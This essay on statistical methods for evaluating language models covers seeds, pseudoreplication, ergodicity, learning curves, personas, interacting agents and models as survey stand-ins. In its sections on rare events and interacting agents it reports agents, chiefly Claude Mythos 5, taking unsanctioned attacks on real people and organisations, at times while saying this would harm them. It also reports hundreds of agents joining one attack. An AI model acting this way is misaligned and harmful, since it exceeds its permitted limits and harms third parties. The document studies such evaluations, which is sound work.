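Testing a claim about the effects of training requires several training runs. Developers start training from random weights and present the data in a random order. A number called the seed determines both, so two runs that differ only in their seeds produce different models. Suppose a researcher trains one copy of a model on bad medical advice, leaves another copy alone, and asks each a thousand questions. The answers can show that these two models differ. But for the claim that bad medical advice makes models malicious, the experimental unit is the training run, and the researcher has only one in each condition. Researchers can often afford to repeat a short period of further training with ten seeds, but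 not to train a large model from scratch ten times. People outside the company can't retrain a commercial model from scratch at all.

Argyle and colleagues recommend repeating a task with models of different sizes and families to support claims about language models in general. They note that models in the same family tend to perform alike and to differ from other providers' models. A failure by a single model is especially hard to generalise, because it could come from the prompt or the model's safety training rather than a limit that all language models share.

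Models from the same family are therefore clusters too. Suppose a study tests four models from each of three companies, and the correlation within a company is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the 12 models provide about as much information as five independent ones. Akimitsu's standard errors don't allow for similarity between models from the same company. This probably matters little for the main result, because the standard error was almost the same when Akimitsu allowed only for similarity between answers to the same problem.

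An older idea was to create a population from a single network. In *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models*, Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2023) argued that a single model, like a single person, might be an outlier. So they made 50 variants of each of several small models, such as BERT and GPT-2. In each variant, every neuron had a 10 per cent chance of being switched off. Those neurons stayed off throughout the experiment, so they could test the same variant repeatedly.

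Roberts and colleagues used these populations to test whether models, like people, connect a category more strongly with its typical members, for example birds with sparrows more than with penguins. The populations showed this effect, but the original models had exaggerated it. The populations showed little sign of another human tendency, to reuse a sentence structure one has just read. The researchers concluded that single models tend to make human-like behaviour look more common than it is.

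The method is a good test of whether an effect survives slight damage to the network, but the variants are not independent models, because they all come from the same training run and share most of their components. A researcher could also create 5,000 variants as easily as 50 and make almost any difference statistically significant, which would again be pseudoreplication. Roberts and colleagues do not claim that their populations resemble a group of people.

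More recent studies create variety in ways that also work with commercial models. Kocielnik and colleagues gave each model 30 personas, and Cloos and colleagues let 13 agents build up their own memories. The first method can show how much a model's behaviour depends on the persona, and the second how far agents built on one model diverge, but both have the same limit, because the results in each case still come from one set of weights.

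### Counting rare events

Rare and serious behaviour often comes in bursts, so the choice of unit is especially important. The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a cybersecurity test that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. The agents had internet access, and AISI had switched off some of the developers' safety filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people or organisations.

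| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Runs went wrong in 10 of 122 cases, or 8 per cent. Dividing the 19 actions by 122 gives 16 per cent, which overstates how often runs go wrong, because an agent that has taken one such action may take several more in pursuit of the same plan. AISI says that the 19 cases were not separate incidents and that most came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. The number of actions is still useful for judging how far an agent went once it had started.

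The choice of unit also affects the comparison between models. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 21 per cent of its runs (95 per cent interval about 11 to 35 per cent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3 per cent. Fisher's exact test on the runs gives p ≈ 0.02. Treating the 19 actions as independent events would give about 0.002, which makes the evidence look much stronger.

Even 0.02 is probably too low, because the runs were not fully independent. One agent left messages and materials in public, and agents in later runs found and used them. One run could make the next more likely to go wrong, much as a false note could spread between agents that share a memory. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its limits. If this happened more often with one model than another, the comparison between them would be unfair.

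The 44 clean runs provide limited evidence about the other five models because they amount to only about nine runs per model. A model that misbehaved in 20 per cent of its runs would still have a 13 per cent chance of completing nine without an incident. To be 95 per cent confident that a model misbehaves in fewer than one run in 10,000, an evaluator needs about 30,000 independent runs without an incident.

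In a simulation, an evaluator can safely collect more runs and stop them from influencing one another. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often attacked even when it said, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but they found similar results in models from other providers.

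## When population figures can replace individual subjects

Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 21 per cent of its runs in AISI's test. A developer may want to use that figure, which describes a set of runs, to predict what one particular agent will do tomorrow. Predicting one member's behaviour from a group's is safe under three conditions: the members are interchangeable, so none has a lasting tendency of its own; their behaviour does not drift; and they do not affect one another.

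### Ergodicity

If you throw six fair dice repeatedly, each number comes up about a sixth of the time, and the same is true if you throw just one of them. If each of the six dice is instead loaded to land on a different number, the six together still show every number equally often, but any one die shows the same number every time.

The fair dice are ergodic, but the loaded dice are not. A group is ergodic when the spread across its members at one moment equals the spread of one member over a long time. The term comes from physics. According to *When Average Isn't Good Enough*, the psychologist Peter Molenaar (2004) was apparently the first to connect it with drawing conclusions about individual people from group results.

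Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, divide the requirement for substituting population figures for individual subjects into homogeneity (the same process describes every member) and stationarity (the process's mean and variance stay constant). Language model sessions that start out alike may not stay homogeneous, since the model may stick to its own first answer in each one.

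In Ellen Hamaker's typing example, fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have more practice, but any one person makes more mistakes when typing faster. Similarly, among agents that repair software, those that run the most tests might make the fewest false reports, even if each agent runs most of its tests and makes most of its false reports on hard tasks.

To find out how much this matters in practice, Fisher and colleagues reanalysed six studies that had measured people's moods or heartbeats dozens or hundreds of times. They treated each study's data both as a series of measurements for each person and as a series of snapshots of the whole group.

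The averages agreed for 14 of the 15 variables, but this is weak evidence of ergodicity because both sets of averages came largely from the same numbers. Averaging a complete table gives the same result whether the rows or the columns are averaged first.

The standard deviations were 3.8 to 13.2 times larger for individuals than for groups. For depressed mood, on a scale from 0 to 100, they were 22.0 for individuals and 2.8 for groups. The group figure is close to the spread one would expect in the average of 78 people, which is 22.0 / √78 ≈ 2.5. It is almost certainly too small to be the spread among the 78 people at one moment, since 43 of them had an anxiety or depressive disorder and the rest were healthy. The ratio therefore doesn't show that one person's mood varies eight times as much as moods differ between people.

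The correlations are better evidence. Depressed mood and loss of pleasure had an average correlation of 0.75 across people, but only 0.47 within one person over time. The within-person correlations had a standard deviation of 0.23. With about 130 ratings per person, chance alone would give a standard deviation of roughly 0.07, so the link really was stronger in some people than in others. Fear and avoidance had a correlation of 0.46 across people and 0.23 within them. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* reports that a few people even had a negative correlation between the two, as if fear made them more likely to approach a situation.

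In these two examples, the group correlation was too high but had the right sign for the average person, which makes it useful as a starting guess. *Statistics is not measurement* therefore goes too far in concluding that differences between people are uninformative about changes within a person. It calls the opposite assumption the ergodic fallacy.

An experimenter can check a model in much the same way. Suppose 50 sessions each receive 40 similar requests in random order, and the model refuses 30 per cent of them overall. If the sessions are interchangeable and each answer is independent of the last, the sessions' refusal rates should have a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 40), or about 7 percentage points. A standard deviation of 20 points would mean that the sessions differ or that answers within a session tend to repeat earlier ones. Either way, 30 per cent is a poor forecast for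 a session already under way. The experimenter should also plot the refusal rate from the first request to the fortieth, since a rise or fall would show drift.

### When no individual is lost

Single answers from stateless sessions meet all three conditions if the prompt, the model version and the sampling settings stay the same. Suppose a model gives a one-word answer to a question in each of 2,000 new sessions, and answers "yes" in 240 of them. The rate of "yes" is 12 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 10.6 to 13.4 per cent. The best forecast for the next session is also a 12 per cent chance of "yes".

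Studying one of these sessions more closely would not improve that forecast, because they all start in the same state. Resetting one session to its starting point 2,000 times would be the same experiment as starting 2,000 sessions. The distribution of behaviour across sessions is therefore the model's disposition under that prompt, and no session has a separate disposition that averaging could hide.

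If the model reasons before it answers, the rate still holds for a session that has not started, but it may not hold once the model has written its reasoning, as the seventy-thirty split showed.

Forecasts of totals require even less, only that the tested sessions be a fair sample of the sessions in actual use. An average rate of password leaks, for example, gives the expected total whether every session carries the same small risk or a few sessions are almost certain to leak.

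### Averaged learning curves

Suppose 20 agents practise a skill for 20 hours. Each agent switches suddenly from always failing to always succeeding, and one agent does so each hour. The average success rate rises in a straight line from 0 to 100 per cent, by 5 percentage points an hour. A reader who saw only this average would wrongly think that each agent learned gradually.

The average success rate of twenty agents rises from zero by 5 points an hour if every agent improves by 5 points, or if one agent an hour suddenly gains the skill and always succeeds from then on. After ten hours the average is 50 per cent in both cases, but the forecasts for a single agent differ. If learning is gradual, an agent that has just failed has a 55 per cent chance of success an hour later. If it is sudden, that agent is one of the ten that still lack the skill, and only one of them will gain it in the next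 hour, so its chance is 10 per cent.

In 1956, William Estes warned that an infinite variety of individual learning curves could produce the same average curve, as *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* recounts. Gallistel and colleagues (2004) later examined individual curves and found abrupt, often step-like rises. In experiments where people repeatedly study the same list, average recall improves gradually, and many researchers have inferred that each person's memory of the list does too. *Revisiting Hebb* argues that the average doesn't guarantee this.

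The share of Eko agents that had reached the island's tallest platform rose over many hours, but this doesn't show whether any agent's climbing improved gradually.

Repeated tests can distinguish the two explanations. Suppose each of the 20 agents makes five attempts, each starting from a copy of its memory saved after ten hours. If learning is sudden, every agent will either succeed on all five attempts or fail on all five. If every agent has a 50 per cent chance on each attempt, only about one of the 20 will do so.

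Another remedy is to line up the agents' records at the moment each one mastered the skill before averaging them, which gives a backward learning curve. If each agent learns suddenly, the averaged curve will have a step. But lining up the records at the first success can create a step where there is none. An agent with a constant 30 per cent chance of success will have a record of 0 per cent before its first success, 100 per cent at that point and about 30 per cent afterwards. The experimenter should use one set of attempts to find the moment of mastery and a separate set to draw the curve.

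Individual records can also mislead, because a few lucky attempts in a row can look like a breakthrough. Estes and Maddox (2005), in *Risks of drawing inferences about cognitive processes from model fits*, therefore treat the choice between individual and averaged data as a trade-off between risks. If an experimenter can run only one attempt per agent per hour, the average may be the only useful curve, but the experimenter shouldn't use it to support a claim about how any one agent learns.

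### Mixtures of personas

An average can also hide effects that go in opposite directions. Suppose a model takes on a cautious persona in half its sessions and a defiant one in the other half. Without a warning in the prompt, both personas help with a harmful request 30 per cent of the time. With the warning, the cautious persona helps 10 per cent of the time and the defiant one 50 per cent. The overall rate is 30 per cent either way, so a developer who looked only at that rate would miss that the warning makes half the sessions safer and the other half more dangerous.

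Some averages in medicine are poor guides to individuals. *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* notes that people with mood disorders have higher levels of the hormone cortisol on average. But when researchers followed 30 individuals over time, the relation between mood and cortisol differed greatly from person to person.

Speelman and McGann (2020), in *Statements About the Pervasiveness of Behavior Require Data*, recommend examining how many individuals show an effect as well as its average size. With language models, this requires collecting several answers from each session under each condition. A developer who already suspects that personas matter can instead estimate the effect separately for each persona, provided they can identify the persona by something other than the harmful behaviour.

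Even a correct average holds only for the mixture of personas that the experimenter measured. Suppose the ordinary assistant helps with a harmful request 2 per cent of the time and another persona does so 40 per cent of the time. If the second persona appears in 5 per cent of test sessions, the overall rate is 3.9 per cent. If it appears in 20 per cent of real conversations, the overall rate there is 9.6 per cent, although neither persona behaves differently. A developer can calculate the average for a new mixture from the two personas' separate rates, but not from the overall rate alone.

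### Conversations that diverge

In long conversations, a model's behaviour can change even when the average stays flat. Suppose a model accepts a user's false claim 20 per cent of the time at the start of every conversation. By the fiftieth turn, the rate is 5 per cent in half of the conversations and 35 per cent in the other half. The average is still 20 per cent, but users in the second group now get bad answers seven times as often as those in the first. An experimenter can detect this by forking each conversation at the first and fiftieth turns and sampling several answers at each point.

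A population average can also rise when the rate in each conversation stays the same. Suppose a model flatters the user in 10 per cent of its replies in 800 conversations and 40 per cent in another 200, and these rates never change. Users who get more flattery keep talking, so only the 200 conversations continue past the tenth turn. The average rate is 16 per cent for the first ten turns and 40 per cent after that, because the conversations with less flattery have ended. Someone who saw only the averages could wrongly conclude that the model flatters users more as a conversation goes on.

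Comparing early and late replies within the same conversations avoids this error. In the example, the rate in the 200 long conversations would be 40 per cent throughout. But the comparison covers only conversations that became long, and the rate in the others might have changed if their users had stayed.

### Agents that interact

When agents respond to one another, knowing how each behaves on average may not help much in predicting what the group will do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave a well-known example in 1978. A hundred people stand in a square, and each will join a riot once enough others have joined. One person needs nobody else, the next needs one other rioter, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and eventually all 100 riot. If the second person had needed two others instead of one, the first would have rioted alone, even though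 the crowd would have been almost identical on average.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents (about 58 per cent) had joined the same attack. Because the agents could influence one another, this share is a single observation of a group, and a second group might produce a very different share. It also doesn't mean that one agent working alone would attack 58 per cent of the time.

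Experiments can show how much the group matters. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models write strategies for games in which selfish play benefits the individual but harms the group. The prompt specified either a collective or a selfish attitude. The models described each strategy in words and then turned it into a program, and the programs played in groups of up to 256.

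In one game, each player could keep one unit or contribute it to a common pool. The game doubled the pool and divided it equally among all players. A contributor therefore got back half of their unit in a group of four, but only about 3 per cent in a group of 64.

The researchers first tested the programs individually, recording how each responded to all 5,461 possible histories of a short game with three opponents. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's selfish programs cooperated 14 per cent of the time, not much more than those of Claude Haiku 4.5 (8 per cent) and GPT-5.4 Mini (9 per cent). Yet groups consisting entirely of Gemini's selfish programs did well, while groups of GPT's selfish programs earned nearly the lowest possible total.

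The individual average was misleading because it gave every history equal weight. About three quarters of the possible histories lead up to the last round, when Gemini's selfish programs cooperated as rarely as the others. Gemini's programs cooperated far more in the earlier rounds, which contributed little to the average but made up most of the game.

Group size also had a large effect. In a game about harvesting a shared resource, Gemini's programs did well in groups of four, whatever the mix of attitudes. In groups of 64, total welfare was only about halfway between the worst and best possible totals, even when every program had the collective attitude. The programs in both group sizes came from the same set, so a test with four agents would not have revealed the poor result in large groups.

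Willis and colleagues also simulated users who copied whichever model and attitude earned the most. After 2,000 rounds of copying, average welfare was far lower when the groups were large.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a common pool | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 91% | 15% |

Much of this decline came from changes in what users chose. In the first game, 40 per cent of users ended with a collective attitude when groups were small, compared with 11 per cent when groups were large. The results also depended on how strongly users favoured high earners, so they are more useful as evidence of a risk than as a forecast of what real users will do.

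Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, argue that neither individual agents nor their environment alone can fully explain collective behaviour. Each agent's next state depends on what the others send it, which depends on their own states. Their paper proposes research rather than reporting an experiment, but the games fit its argument. The games also suggest a qualification, since Willis and colleagues could calculate what a group would do from each program's complete rule for responding to others. An average cooperation rate leaves out most of that rule, and nobody has such a rule for an ordinary agent that reads messages and keeps notes.

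Interaction also makes totals less predictable. Suppose a model's sessions produce an average of 100 incidents a month. If the incidents are independent, most months will have between 80 and 120. If they come in bursts of 50 because agents draw one another in, there will be an average of two bursts a month, but about one month in seven will have no incidents and about one in seven will have 200 or more. A developer who tested during a quiet month could conclude that the problem was gone.

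### One model in place of many people

Some researchers use language models as substitutes for human participants, but a distribution that describes the model perfectly may still describe people poorly.

*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) sets out three ways to interpret a language model's answers. The model could be one representative respondent, in which case a thousand answers come from a single typical person. It could represent a whole population, with each answer drawn from a different person. Or it could be a collection of identities that the researcher has to bring out with suitable prompts.

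Under the first interpretation, researchers can learn about typical behaviour but not about how people differ. The second requires the model's answers to vary as people's do. Liang reports that Mei and colleagues (2024) found far less variation in the answers of models that are now old than in people's answers in economic games. People's answers also clustered around several choices, whereas the models' answers usually clustered around one.

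A common kind of test can miss this problem. Mei and colleagues measured how probable each answer was among people, and found that a model's answers were on average more probable than a person's. Suppose half of all people choose A, 30 per cent choose B and 20 per cent choose C. The average probability of a person's answer is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. A model that always chooses A scores 0.50, so the test rates it as more human than a person, even though it never chooses B or C, as half of people do.

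Under the third interpretation, personas should supply the missing variety. In one of the games, a model told to act as a mathematician would accept an offer of $1 out of $100, while one told to act as a legislator usually demanded $50. This shows that a persona can change a model's answers, but not that real mathematicians or legislators behave this way.

More ordinary personas may have little effect. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) asked five models to judge a doctor who either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it. The models received personas that matched the age, gender and student status of two groups of people who had judged the same story. A difference of 15.7 years in a persona's age changed the ratings by at most 0.22 points on a six-point scale. However, the human data didn't include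 each person's age, so age may have mattered just as little to people.

The models' answers also clustered at the top of the scale. Depending on the model, 45 to 71 per cent of responses gave the highest rating on all three questions about whether the doctor acted from duty. In two of the four versions of the story, Gemini 2.5 Pro's duty ratings did not vary.

The average judgments of the doctor's character looked much better, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.95 between the model averages and those of the first group of people. But each correlation used only four averages, one for each version of the story. Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.92 even though it rated keeping quiet and going to the newspapers almost equally. Every model also saw more desire to help others in a doctor who reported the fraud than in one who kept quiet, by 0.65 to 3.52 points, whereas people in the first group did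 not (a difference of −0.01 points).

Low variation in a model's responses can also produce effects that people do not show. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison by Cui and colleagues (2025) of model responses with the results of 156 published experiments. Models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81 per cent of the main effects, but up to 83 per cent of the effects that were not significant in people were significant in models.

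If a model's answers vary less than people's, a small difference can be statistically significant in the model's data but not in human data. Suppose two versions of a question differ by 0.1 points, and 200 respondents answer each. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error of the difference is 0.15, and the result is far from significant. If a model's answers have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error is 0.03 and p is about 0.001. The model may also exaggerate the difference itself. In the comparisons that Hullman and colleagues review, models overestimated the size of human effects.

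They therefore recommend against treating simulated answers as human data to confirm a hypothesis. A safer method, which they call statistical calibration, uses a small human sample to correct a large simulated one. Suppose 10,000 simulated answers average 4.6. For 200 real people, the simulated answers average 4.5 and the people's own answers average 3.9, so the simulated answers are 0.6 too high on average. The corrected estimate is 4.6 − 0.6 = 4.0.

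The correction removes the model's average error if the 200 people are a random sample of the population of interest. It adds more precision when the model is better at predicting differences between people. With a very large simulated sample and the best weighting, n people give as much precision as n / (1 − r²) people would without the simulated answers, where r is the correlation between real and simulated answers. The 200 people are then equivalent to about 220 if r is 0.3, and about 390 if r is 0.7. A model whose answers barely vary from persona to persona will usually give a gain near the lower figure.

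Models can do better with more information about each person. Park and colleagues (2024), as reported by Hullman and colleagues, gave models long interviews with about 1,000 people. The models predicted these people's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. For example, if people repeated 80 per cent of their answers, the models would have got 68 per cent right. Some of that accuracy may come from questions on which most people agree. The method also needs an interview with every individual, so researchers can't use it to predict one person's answers from population figures alone.

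### Deciding what to measure

The table applies to sessions, agents and simulated people. "Yes" assumes that the tested sample matches the sessions or agents the claim is about.

| Claim | System | Do population figures suffice? | What to measure if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often a new session will give a certain answer | Stateless sessions with one fixed prompt | Yes | – |
| How many incidents to expect in total | Any system | Yes for the average, but not for how far the total may vary | How strongly incidents cluster, over many separate periods or groups |
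| What a session will do next | A session that has already reasoned or has a long history | No | Several answers from copies of that session |
| Whether a treatment affects all sessions alike | Sessions with different personas | No, they give only the average effect | The effect within each persona or session, with repeated answers |
| Whether behaviour changes as conversations get longer | Long conversations | Only for the average change, and only if the same conversations supply the early and late figures | Repeated answers from copies of each conversation at several points |
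| Whether learning is sudden or gradual | Persistent agents | No | Repeated tests of each agent, from memory saved at each stage |
| What one agent will do next week | A persistent agent | Only as a starting guess | Repeated tests on copies of the agent with its current memory |
| What a group will do | Agents that interact | No, if the figures come from agents tested alone | Many separate groups of the intended size and mix |
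| How people would answer | A model standing in for people | No | A human sample, with simulated answers only as a supplement |
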